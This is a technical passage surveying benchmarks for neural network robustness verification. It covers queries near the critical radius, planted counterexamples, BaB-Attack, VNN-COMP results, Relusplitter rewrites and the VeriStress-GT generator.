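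For violated targets with a violated source, the average time rose fivefold, and 116 of the 120 pairs were slower than solving from scratch. All of these pairs come from one network with 26 violated answers. Pairs join only queries about the same image, so at least 11 of the 26 answers must be about one image, because with ten or fewer per image they could make at most 105 pairs. The 120 pairs are closer to a few independent observations than to 120, and they don't show whether warm starts slow down violated queries in general.

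It is also unclear whether the source or the target in these pairs has the larger radius. The description of the setup implies that the source does, but the discussion of the results refers to starting from a smaller radius. If the source had the smaller radius, the target would need no solver, because its region would already contain the source's counterexample.

The results for timeouts are probably worse than they look. All 191 targets in the last three rows finished with a warm start, but 474 queries had originally timed out. The table most likely omits those that timed out again, in which case the averages of 341 to 877 seconds cover only the successes. Bosman and colleagues report 300 rescued timeouts across all kinds of warm start in their conclusion, but the counts in their results add up to 255.

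The reported results do not separate the rescued queries by answer. On mnist-net_256x4, most of the 192 timeouts were on the coarse grid and probably well above ε*, so the 140 rescued queries probably include many violated ones. If so, a tree from a proof at a smaller radius helped SYMPHONY find counterexamples that it had missed in an hour. This is plausible because the end nodes of such a tree have many neurons already fixed, which makes a relaxed solution there more likely to be a real input.

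### Counterexamples hidden from gradient attacks

Most modern verifiers run an attack first. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides queries built so that this attack fails even though a counterexample exists. The queries are meant to catch verifiers that wrongly report "verified", which is hard when the right answer is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks with between 10 and 75 inputs, and for each network planted a counterexample near each of ten training inputs. The training objective has two parts. One raises the score of a chosen wrong class at the planted point until it leads by 0.01. The other is adversarial training, which removes the counterexamples that an attack can find. They kept the attack's results from up to 300 earlier rounds of adversarial training, because otherwise the network became vulnerable to old attacks again as it learned to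 resist new ones.

They then attacked the finished networks with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples (79 per cent). This share reflects how the networks were trained, so it cannot be used to estimate how often attacks fail on ordinary networks.

Zhou and colleagues also trained one of the architectures in four settings without limiting the wrong class's lead, using a standard loss that keeps increasing it. On average, between 0 and 1.2 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 when the lead was limited. The points were planted in the same way both times, so a counterexample with a larger negative margin appears to be much easier to find.

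The hidden counterexamples also lie in very small pockets. For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated that the nearest correctly classified input was on average 0.00026 from the planted point for a query radius of 0.5, and 0.00073 for a radius of 0.2. Every component of the planted change is at least 98 per cent of the radius, so if the region has no other counterexamples, these queries are only about 2 per cent above their critical radius.

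Four verifiers, in seven configurations, had 100 seconds per query. When α,β-CROWN split on neurons, it found a counterexample in about ten of the 206 queries, judging by its published averages. The highest share of counterexamples found for any architecture was 65 per cent, which α,β-CROWN reached by splitting the input region instead. This figure averages the shares for two networks, one with a single hidden counterexample and one with ten, and amounts to four counterexamples out of 11.

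On two networks with an averaging layer, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported all the violated queries as verified when they split on neurons. The cause was a bug in a library that both tools use, and its developers have since fixed it. Such errors are hard to notice if no other tool can find a counterexample. The yearly competition later adopted a version of the benchmark in which every query is violated (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

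### Searching the neuron states for a counterexample

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how often attacks miss counterexamples on networks that were not trained to hide them. They ran AutoAttack and two strong versions of projected gradient descent, each with 500 starts of 1,000 steps, on all 10,000 test images of two standard data sets. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the images for which no attack had found a counterexample. Some images remained undecided, with neither a counterexample nor a proof.

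Zhang and colleagues then tried two slower methods, Gurobi with the usual integer program and their own BaB-Attack, on the undecided images with a one-hour limit. BaB-Attack uses branch and bound to look for counterexamples instead of proofs. The table covers the six networks, all adversarially trained, that had more than one undecided image. The times are averages over the runs that finished.

| Network | Radius | Violated, found by gradient attacks | Undecided | Found by Gurobi | Found by BaB-Attack |
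|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| Digits B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| Photographs C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| Photographs D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| Photographs E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| Photographs F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

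BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200 undecided images. The gradient attacks had already found 13,430, so they missed at least 0.65 per cent of the violated queries. The true share could be as high as 19 per cent if all 3,200 undecided images had counterexamples. The remaining 3,112 images are probably a mixture of safe and violated queries, but these results don't show which are which.

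Six other attacks that search the input space did little better. The most successful, which makes random square-shaped changes to the image, found seven counterexamples among the 3,200.

BaB-Attack searches in a different order from ordinary verifiers, which usually split the case with the worst bound next and so tend to produce a wide, shallow tree. A case with few fixed neurons still has a loose relaxation, and counterexamples usually appear only deep in the tree. BaB-Attack therefore splits on several neurons at once and computes bounds for the resulting cases on a GPU. It discards the cases with positive bounds, randomly selects some of the rest, favouring those with the most negative bounds, and repeats the process on the selected cases.

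A second search in BaB-Attack starts from the near misses of the gradient attacks, which are inputs with a small positive margin. It fixes the neurons whose states most of these inputs share and uses an optimiser to choose the states of the rest. On network B, the search from the top of the tree found 6 counterexamples by itself and 31 when combined with the search from near misses. A failed attack can therefore still shorten the later search. According to Zhang's conference slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, α,β-CROWN has incorporated the method.

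Two solvers from 2025 use the same idea inside a complete verifier. ABONN, from *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, scores each open case by its depth in the tree and how negative its bound is, weighted equally. It usually continues with the highest-scoring case but sometimes tries a neglected one. The paper's baseline is a plain branch-and-bound solver that takes cases in the order they arose. Both ABONN and the baseline test the relaxed solution of each case on the real network.

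With a limit of 1,000 seconds, ABONN finished 248 of 336 queries about small colour photographs, α,β-CROWN finished 110 and the plain solver finished 76. The machine had eight processor cores, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its speed depends on graphics processors. On 216 queries about digits, ABONN finished 149 and the plain solver 154, so ABONN's new order did not help there.

The paper also separates verified and violated queries for one digit network and one photograph network. On the digit network, ABONN and the plain solver took almost the same time on verified queries, and ABONN was faster on violated ones. On the photograph network, the plain solver used its full 1,000 seconds on many violated queries that ABONN answered much sooner. ABONN was also faster on that network's verified queries, perhaps because its order led to better choices of which neuron to split.

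Oliva, from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, is a successor by an overlapping team. It has a greedy version and a randomised version, which makes more random choices early in the search. On one photograph network with 196 queries, the greedy version finished 131 and the randomised version 112. On another with 173 queries, the greedy version finished 154 and the randomised version 159. Both use the same bounds and neuron-splitting rule, so these differences come from search order and chance.

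### What makes a violated query quick

A gradient attack can find a counterexample in seconds, even if the property is violated in only a tiny part of the region. Suppose the margin is linear over the whole region. Just above ε*, the violated part is one corner of the cube. For an image with 784 pixels, halving the distance to ε* shrinks this corner's volume by a factor of $2^{784}$, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it. Projected gradient descent still finds it from every starting point, because the gradient is the same everywhere and leads to that corner.

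In a real network, the margin has many local minima. At ε*, usually only the lowest has reached zero, so most attack starts may fail at radii just above ε*, as in the invented network at a radius of 0.51. As the radius grows, more minima drop below zero and more starts succeed. The networks of Zhou and colleagues are an extreme case, because their training raised the margin almost everywhere except in the planted pockets.

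Very close to ε*, finding an input with a negative margin may not settle the query either. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Accepting an input slightly outside the region amounts to asking the query at a slightly larger radius, so a query just below ε* could have both a valid proof and an accepted counterexample. The 2026 rules are meant to prevent this conflict.

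Without a successful attack, the solver has to rely on its bounds to decide which cases to examine first. Far above ε*, the cases that contain counterexamples may have clearly worse bounds than the others. Near ε*, the smallest margin in such a case is only just below zero, and the relaxation error can easily be larger than the difference between that margin and the margin of a safe case. The search order is then close to random. If only one of $N$ cases contains a counterexample, the solver examines about half of them on average before finding it. A violated query just above ε* could therefore take about half as long as a proof just below it.

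## Benchmarks whose radii are chosen to be hard

Queries that every solver answers within a second, or that no solver can answer, do not help to compare solvers. Benchmark makers therefore want queries between these extremes, and the region near the critical radius is an obvious place to look. They can fix an image and search for a radius at which the query is hard, or fix a radius and search for images that are hard at that radius. Either way, running times on the benchmark are a poor guide to how long an ordinary query takes.

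### A hard radius for every image

*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) tests a new way of choosing which neuron to split, which required many difficult queries. Researchers call this collection of queries the OVAL set, after the Oxford group that published it. Lu and Kumar trained the networks to classify small colour photographs robustly. For each image, they drew one wrong class at random and asked whether the network could score that class above the correct one anywhere within the radius. Because the query ignores the other wrong classes, its answer may change at a larger radius than the image's ε*.

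They reasoned that at small radii most neurons are stable and proofs are easy, while at large radii counterexamples can be easy to find. They expected the hardest radii to be those that leave many neurons unstable. To find them, they ran a binary search with BaBSR, Bunel and colleagues' solver, which splits the neuron with the highest score. They kept a radius if BaBSR proved the query or reached its time limit, and discarded it if BaBSR found a counterexample. The set therefore covers the safe side of the difficulty peak, plus some timed-out queries whose answers were unknown.

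For their smallest network, which has 3,172 ReLU neurons, the search produced 1,666 queries, each with a one-hour time limit. Lu and Kumar sorted these into three classes by BaBSR's running time. The last four columns of the table give average times in seconds. Gurobi solves the query as an integer program. The learned ranking is a neural network trained to predict which split will improve the bound most.

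| Class | BaBSR's time on the query | Queries | BaBSR | Gurobi | Learned ranking | Learned ranking, updated during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 800 s | 467 | 545 | 1,499 | 273 | 209 |
| Medium | 800 to 2,400 s | 773 | 1,370 | 2,241 | 592 | 556 |
| Hard | over 2,400 s or timeout | 426 | 3,128 | 2,251 | 1,577 | 1,369 |

The updated ranking chooses better splits, which was enough to cut the time for hard queries to about what BaBSR takes on medium ones, and the time for medium queries to about what BaBSR takes on easy ones. The share of hard queries that timed out fell from 41 to 18 per cent.

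The classes reflect BaBSR's performance at least as much as the queries themselves. Gurobi took almost the same time on medium and hard queries. It was much slower than BaBSR on the easy ones and faster on the hard ones, partly because queries were classed as hard when BaBSR was slow on them, whatever the reason, so BaBSR's average there had to be high. The learned ranking uses the same bounds as BaBSR and differs only in its splits, and its times rise from easy to hard by almost the same factor (5.8, against 5.7 for BaBSR).

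The same bias affects the sets for two larger networks, where BaBSR had two hours per query. BaBSR solved all 550 queries because Lu and Kumar built the sets from queries that it could finish. The learned ranking was about 1.7 times as fast on average, but it timed out on 13 per cent of the queries for one network and 5 per cent for the other.

A side experiment compared BaBSR with Neurify, a solver from another group, on the 200 handwritten-digit queries that BaBSR had solved fastest, all within a minute. Neurify timed out on 183 of them after two minutes. BaBSR may well be the better solver, but choosing the queries by BaBSR's speed exaggerates its lead.

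Solvers have improved a lot since then. The aircraft properties from the Reluplex work originally took between seconds and days to check, and some checks never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three solvers settled all 186 in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware accounts for part of this gain. A benchmark that is hard for the best current solver can become easy within a few years, so its makers have to keep choosing new queries.

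### Where a time limit puts the radius

Lu and Kumar's search can only find the radius at which queries become hard for BaBSR, which need not be close to the radius where the answer changes. For example, the invented network with pairs of neurons has a critical radius of exactly 0.5. Suppose that a solver computes a million bounds per second and that a search takes every timeout to mean that the radius is too large. The search then ends at the largest radius at which the solver can prove robustness within its time limit, even if that radius is below 0.5.

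| Pairs of neurons | Time limit | Largest radius proved | Share of ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 second | 0.408 | 82% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 0.488 | 98% |
| 40 | 1 second | 0.367 | 73% |
| 40 | 1 hour | 0.396 | 79% |

With 20 pairs and a limit of one hour, the search ends very close to ε*. With 40 pairs, the same solver and limit leave a fifth of the safe radii unproved. The critical radius is the same, but the larger network needs more splits at every radius above 1/3, so the solver runs out of time at a smaller radius. A tuned radius may likewise be further below ε* on larger trained networks.

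All four radii in the table are as hard as this solver can manage, but the joint relaxation of the two neurons in a pair proves robustness at each one with a single calculation. A benchmark tuned this way would show a huge advantage for a solver with the joint relaxation and very little difference between solvers that share the triangle relaxation.

### Fixed radii and filtered images

Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that the yearly competition exists to compare methods objectively for scalability and speed. Anyone may propose a benchmark, and some come from the teams whose solvers compete on them. Both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and the 2026 report cap the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, although a few sets in 2026 exceed this.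 A proposer with 200 queries can therefore allow an average of less than two minutes for each, and the number of unsolved queries depends on how the proposer divides the time.

Many proposers fix the radius and filter the images. In the benchmark of two vision transformers (image classifiers built from the same components as language models), the radius is always 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed every image for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample from 1,000 starts of 100 steps, and every image that a simple linear bound could already verify. For the remaining images, 1/255 falls inside the verification gap left by these two methods. Since the gap can be wide, the radius may be close to ε* for some of these images and far below it for others.

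The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on this benchmark and four others from 2026. The last column is for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that runs an attack and computes linear bounds but never splits.

| Benchmark | How the proposers chose queries | Queries | Verified | Violated | Unsolved | SuperSimple: verified, violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | removed quick counterexamples and quick proofs | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 0, 0 |
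| CIFAR-100 photographs | removed quick proofs | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0, 33 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | removed quick proofs | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0, 35 |
| Challenging Certified Training | sampled by α,β-CROWN's running time | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0, 11 |
| CORA | no filter described | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 21, 126 |

The time limit was 100 seconds per query for the first three benchmarks and averaged 30 seconds for CORA. On CORA, SuperSimple settled 147 queries and the best solvers settled 152, so years of work on branch and bound made almost no difference there. On the CIFAR-100 set, SuperSimple settled 33 queries and α,β-CROWN settled 160. Both found 33 counterexamples, so the whole difference comes from proofs, of which SuperSimple produced none. This may partly reflect its settings, since α,β-CROWN verified some of the queries in less than three seconds.

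Removing the images with known counterexamples makes wrong proofs harder to catch. On the vision transformers, the solver ACT reported all 200 queries as verified and won the benchmark, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. ACT verified only 35 of the CIFAR-100 queries, and the organisers penalised it for ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. No one has shown that any of its 200 answers is wrong, but the rules require a counterexample to overturn a claim of safety, and the proposers had removed the images where counterexamples were easy to find. They acknowledge that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers.

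Filtering queries with only an attack doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are hard. In a benchmark on electrical power networks, the size of the allowed change and the violation threshold were adjusted until a simple gradient attack no longer found counterexamples. α,β-CROWN still settled 68 of the 69 queries, with an average time limit of ten minutes. Six were violated, so the attack used for tuning had missed counterexamples.

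### Times for violated and verified queries

Ladner and colleagues also publish each solver's time on each query, so the times for violated and verified queries can be compared. Among the first 150 queries of the CIFAR-100 set, 25 are violated. α,β-CROWN settled each of these in 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. It usually needed 18 to 25 seconds for a verified query, though a few took less than three. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, needed less than 4 seconds for every violated query in this group and more than 7 seconds for every verified one.

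This comparison exaggerates the difference between safe and violated queries, because the proposers removed the safe images that a simple bound could verify but kept a share of the violated images regardless of difficulty. Many of the violated images could have a critical radius far below the query radius. Any violated queries that the attacks missed are probably among the unsolved ones, so they have no recorded time.

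Results differ on the traffic sign benchmark, which uses five preset radii, the largest 15 times the smallest, for three images per network instead of searching for hard radii. Under a limit of 480 seconds, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, Vibecheck for 22, PyRAT for one and the other solvers for none. No solver verified any query. Counterexamples were evidently common at these radii, but most solvers could not find them. The networks are binarized, so each neuron passes on only the sign of its input. The gradient of a sign function is zero almost everywhere, which probably leaves ordinary gradient attacks without a direction to follow.

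### The same networks with and without selection

Konstantin Kaulen published results for the queries from which he sampled his benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, so the effect of selection can be measured. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, which were trained to favour robustness that solvers can prove. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds and a radius fixed in advance. The table covers the images that each network classifies correctly. The violated counts are calculated from his accuracy figures, assuming that no misclassified image timed out, since such an image is its own counterexample.

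| Data and radius | Network | Correct images | Verified | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 8,354 | 6,604 | 1,092 | 658 |
| | wide | 8,537 | 6,028 | 1,076 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 5,719 | 3,549 | 2,036 | 134 |
| | wide | 5,774 | 3,460 | 2,182 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 4,121 | 2,781 | 1,104 | 236 |
| | wide | 4,189 | 2,835 | 953 | 401 |

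Of these queries, 8 per cent timed out. The networks trained for the larger CIFAR-10 radius had far fewer timeouts than those trained for the smaller one, so the size of the region does not explain which queries are hard.

Kaulen then divided the queries by running time into four groups: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts. From each network he drew two queries from each of the two fastest groups and three from each of the two slowest. Timeouts make up 30 per cent of the benchmark, nearly four times their share among the correctly classified images. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 63 per cent of the 60 queries, although it had settled about 95 per cent of all 60,000 test queries in Kaulen's run. The 95 per cent figure better reflects how hard it is to check a network at 2/255. The competition result is more useful for comparing solvers, since the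 others settled between 5 and 55 per cent (leaving out one whose answers were all wrong).

The queries seem to be listed in the order of the four groups, since the published times for each network's ten queries generally increase. If so, the last three queries for each network are the ones that had timed out. Of these 18 queries, 15 are still open and three turned out to be violated. Vibecheck found counterexamples for all three in less than nine seconds. The earlier timeouts on those three probably came from failed attacks, so a search that took them as a sign of a difficult proof would have been wrong.

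### Harder networks at the same radius

A benchmark maker can also make a query harder without changing the radius or the image. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Li and Nguyen argue that many existing benchmarks have become ineffective because their queries are too easy or too hard.

A small example shows how such a rewrite can work. Suppose that a neuron's input $z$ lies between 1 and 3 throughout the region. The neuron is always active, so it causes no error in the relaxation. Now replace it with two neurons and a constant:

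$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z).$$

This equation holds for every $z$, but both new neurons are unstable because $z - 2$ ranges from −1 to 1. At $z = 2$, the triangle relaxation lets each neuron's output be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxed value of the expression can be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, while the exact value is 2.

This rewrite leaves the scores, the margin, the counterexamples and ε* unchanged and increases only the solver's error. In the invented network, the share of pairs to split is one minus the ratio of the margin to the error, so a larger error has the same effect as a smaller margin. The rewrite widens the range of radii that are hard for the solver until it includes the query's radius, whereas tuning moves the query's radius towards that range. A joint relaxation of the two new neurons would remove the added error, since the difference between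 their outputs is always exactly $z - 2$.

The Relusplitter benchmark in the 2026 competition has 120 queries, some on original networks and some on rewritten ones. Li and Nguyen took the originals from four older benchmarks, including the aircraft networks and Oval21, a later benchmark in the OVAL series. Queries on rewritten networks have three times the time limit of those on the originals.

| Solver | Verified | Violated |
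|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

These seven solvers found the same number of counterexamples, but the number of proofs they completed ranged from 9 to 96. The mechanism predicts this, because an attack evaluates the network itself, and the rewritten network gives the same outputs. Two other solvers, ACT and NNV, found only 18 and 6 counterexamples. The published totals do not separate the original queries from the rewritten ones, so we cannot tell from them how much of the spread in proofs comes from the rewriting.

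Two solvers settled all 120 queries, so even this set no longer separates the leaders. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to contain such artificial pairs, so the extra time is a poor estimate of how long a real network takes to verify. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) notes that the rewriting preserves the original answer, but that existing benchmarks generally lack known answers. If no solver can settle the original query, the answer to the rewritten copy is also unknown, unlike that of a query built with a proven answer.

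## Instances built just below a known critical radius

An experimenter who knows an input's critical radius, ε*, can place a query at 99 per cent of it and know that the query is robust without running a verifier. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes VeriStress-GT, a generator for such queries written by David Troxell and colleagues. They used nine constructions to produce 225 queries, all meant to be robust. Two of the constructions control how close the query lies to ε*.

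### A radius computed by an optimiser

The networks in the first construction have 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons. For each of the four wrong classes, an integer program finds the size of the smallest input change that lets that class tie with or beat the correct one, much as in Tjeng and colleagues' direct minimisation. The smallest of these four sizes is ε*. Troxell and colleagues then set the query's radius to 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 or 0.9999 times ε*.

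The optimiser has therefore in effect answered each query before a verifier runs on it, so the construction works only for networks that an optimiser can handle. Even if a verifier times out on one of these queries, some method can settle it.

Five verifiers each had 600 seconds per query on a 32-core server. The average times in the table count each timeout as 600 seconds, and the last column covers all 225 queries.

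| Verifier | Verified, of 31 | Average time | Wrong "violated" answers, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 127 s | 2 |
| nnenum | 24 | 136 s | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242 s | 0 |
| Marabou | 19 | 229 s | 5 |
| PyRAT | 19 | 99 s | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had no errors and gave no wrong answers, so it must have left its other 12 queries undecided. If all 12 ran to the limit, they account for 7,200 of the roughly 7,500 seconds it spent, and the 19 verified queries took about 17 seconds each. It either finished early or did not finish at all. PyRAT's 12 failures have a different cause. Of its 25 timeouts in the whole study, 22 were on the polynomial networks described below, so at most three of the 12 can be timeouts and the rest were errors.

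The paper gives one total for all 31 queries, which cover five multipliers and many network sizes, so it does not show whether the failures cluster at 0.9999 or whether the time rose with the multiplier. Troxell and colleagues have published each query's outcome with their code. Grouping those outcomes by multiplier would test the claim directly, since this is one of the few collections where ε/ε* is known for every query.

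### An input placed at a chosen distance from the boundary

The second construction, which needs no integer program, uses networks with two classes and one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron raises its input to a fixed power $d$ instead of applying ReLU, so the margin $\mu(x)$ is a polynomial, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where it equals zero.

Troxell and colleagues find a point $p$ on the boundary by drawing a random line through the input space, along which the margin is a polynomial in one variable, and solving for the polynomial's roots. They then get the original input $x_0$ by moving every component of $p$ by $r = 0.02$ in the direction that raises the margin. The query's radius is $\varepsilon = r - \delta$, so $p$ lies just outside the cube, at a distance $\delta$ that they call the buffer.

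Another part of the boundary could still pass through the cube. To check for this, Troxell and colleagues run an optimiser from 50 random starting points to minimise $\mu(x)^2$ over the cube, and discard the query if it finds a value below $10^{-6}$. This check is an attack, so failing to find such a value doesn't prove that the boundary misses the cube. A verifier's proof can confirm a query's label afterwards, but if the verifier times out, the label still depends on the 50 searches. The labels of the first construction are more reliable.

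The table shows α,β-CROWN's results for networks with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and degree 10, with five queries per buffer and a time limit of 300 seconds. Since $p$ is a boundary point, ε* is at most 0.02, so the second column is a lower bound on ε/ε*.

| Buffer δ | ε as a share of 0.02 | Verified | Timeouts | Average time of the verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 75% | 5 | 0 | 7.9 s |
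| 0.001 | 95% | 4 | 1 | 6.6 s |
| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 1 | 4 | 7.9 s |

Timeouts become more common as the query approaches the boundary, but the queries that finish take no longer. In a second set of single queries with the same network size and degree and a limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN took between 32 and 35 seconds at every buffer from 0.002 down to 0.0002, and timed out at 0.0001. This pattern would appear if the solver either settles a query in one of its early stages, each of which takes a fairly fixed time, or enters a search that grows too fast to finish.

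Timeouts depend on the degree as well as the buffer. With δ fixed at 0.005, none of the queries timed out at even degrees up to 16, but one of five did at degree 18, two at degree 20 and three at degree 22. Changing the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or the number of hidden neurons from 50 to 500, made hardly any difference.

In the second set, α,β-CROWN timed out on all four queries with odd degrees (17, 19, 19 and 21) but verified those with degrees 18, 20 and 22 at the same buffer. Troxell and colleagues do not comment on this difference. Even powers are convex, but odd powers are concave for negative inputs and convex for positive ones, so a relaxation that uses straight-line bounds may be looser for odd powers. If that is the reason, the difference is unrelated to distance from ε*.

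### When the tolerance exceeds the margin

All 225 queries are supposed to be robust, so the eight "violated" answers in the first table are wrong. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances and say that setting the radius to 0.999 times the exact value was enough for several verifiers to report a counterexample.

The invented network with 20 pairs of neurons shows how this can happen. Its smallest margin is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and its critical radius is 0.5, so at a fraction $f$ of the critical radius the smallest margin is $1 - f$. If a solver allows for rounding by accepting any input whose margin is at most 0.0001 as a counterexample, it gives the wrong answer for every safe radius from 0.9999 ε* upwards.

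If all of the network's scores are divided by ten, its classifications don't change and ε* is still 0.5, but the smallest margin becomes $(1 - f)/10$ and the wrong answers start at 0.999 ε*. The scale of the scores therefore affects how close to ε* a solver remains reliable, even though it has no effect on robustness.

Integer programs have a second tolerance that loose limits on the neurons can magnify. In the encoding Tjeng and colleagues used, the variable $a$ must be 0 or 1, and an active neuron satisfies $y \le z - l\,(1 - a)$. Optimisers accept values of $a$ that are almost whole numbers. If $a = 0.99999$ counts as 1 and the computed lower limit is $l = -100$, the neuron's output can exceed its true value $z$ by up to 0.001. The whole margin is 0.001 on a query at 0.999 ε* in the invented network, so an error of this size in a wrong class's score would be enough to produce a false counterexample.

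Rounding can also lead to false proofs. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports that few verifiers rigorously account for rounding errors. Some frameworks round their bounds in the safe direction but typically use an integer-programming solver for the remaining cases, which can undo the guarantee.

The known answers have the same weakness, because an integer-programming solver computed the exact radii. Such solvers usually stop when their best solution is within a small relative gap of the proven bound, often 0.01 per cent. The reported radius could then be 0.01 per cent too large, and a query at 0.9999 times that radius could lie right at the true ε*. At 0.999 times the radius, the margin is ten times the possible error, so the wrong answers there probably come from errors in the verifiers.

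Troxell and colleagues also built violated queries, with a radius larger than the exact one, and found a different kind of bug in a popular verifier they do not name. Before its main search, the verifier could check the wrong classes one by one with an integer program. It appeared to return the last class's result for the whole query, so it reported "verified" when an earlier class had a counterexample but the last one had none. The developers have since fixed the bug.

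Queries slightly above ε* expose this mistake well because usually only the nearest wrong class has a counterexample there, and the faulty routine is right only if that class comes last. At a much larger radius, every wrong class may have a counterexample, and then the order doesn't matter.

### Five measures of difficulty

α,β-CROWN failed to verify 18 of the 53 queries from the two constructions that control the distance to the boundary (34 per cent), and 14 of the 172 from the other seven (8 per cent). This fits the claim that queries near ε* are the hardest, but the constructions also use different networks. One of the seven builds convolutional networks whose layers each shrink any change to their input. All five verifiers proved all 50 of these queries, although the guaranteed margin was as small as 0.0001 for some. The true margin may be larger than the guaranteed one, and a relaxation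 can add little error when every layer contracts.

To separate such causes, Troxell and colleagues propose a "difficulty profile" of five numbers, which they estimate by sampling inputs from the region and without using any particular verifier:

- **Minimum margin**, the smallest margin among the samples. This is the only component meant to measure closeness to a counterexample directly.
- **Relative interval gap**, the difference between that margin and a crude lower bound, divided by the margin. The bound comes from passing an interval for each neuron through the network.
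- **Unstable fraction**, the share of neurons that are unstable.
- **Local-region complexity**, the logarithm of the number of different gradients of the margin, after rounding, among the samples.
- **Effective gradient dimension**, which is about 1 if the margin depends on a single input component and about $k$ if it depends equally on $k$ of them.

Each component's score is its timeout AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen timed-out query has a higher value of that component than a randomly chosen solved query. A score of 0.5 means the component carries no information. For the minimum margin, an informative score would be below 0.5, because small margins should go with timeouts.

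To see what the components can and cannot detect in the invented network, suppose the samples are 1,000 random corners of the cube. Each pair of neurons contributes its maximum at a corner with probability one half, and the best of the 1,000 corners most often has 17 of the 20 pairs at their maximum.

| | Radius 0.30 | Radius 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the proof | 1 | 3,486,784,401 |
| True smallest margin | 0.40 | 0.02 |
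| Sampled minimum margin | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Relative interval gap | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Unstable fraction | 100% | 100% |
| Effective gradient dimension | 20 | 20 |

Local-region complexity does not change either, because the gradients occur in the same proportions at both radii. Only the first two components reflect that the second query is billions of times as hard, and the sampled margin is more than eight times too large. At a radius of 0.55, where a counterexample exists, the best sample would still have a positive margin of about 0.07. A gradient attack with 1,000 random starts would reach the true minimum about 96 per cent of the time.

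The minimum margin is also hard to compare across networks. Troxell and colleagues left the absolute interval gap out of the profile because it depends strongly on the scale of the scores, but the minimum margin depends on that scale too. A margin of 0.1 can be tiny for one network and large for another. The relative gap avoids this problem because it is divided by the sampled margin, but the division also makes it partly a measure of closeness, since it grows without limit as the sampled margin approaches zero.

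Troxell and colleagues attribute the timeouts they explain in detail to components other than the minimum margin. On fully connected digit networks from the yearly competition, the last 16 of 90 queries have relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest, which they take to indicate extremely loose bounds. In the Oval21 benchmark, at most two of the five verifiers proved any of queries 10 to 16, all of which have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000. The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the gradient dimension was small, but it does rise on the rewritten networks in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, the Relusplitter paper, while the minimum margin stays the same.

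### Predicting a timeout during the run

As it runs, a verifier produces better estimates of the margin than random sampling does. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, used these estimates to stop queries they predicted would time out. They recorded the progress of three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval) on up to 11 benchmarks, with a limit of 600 seconds. For each 10-second point in the run, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether the query would still be unsolved at the limit. A run ends early if the classifier's confidence that the query will time out exceeds 99 per cent.

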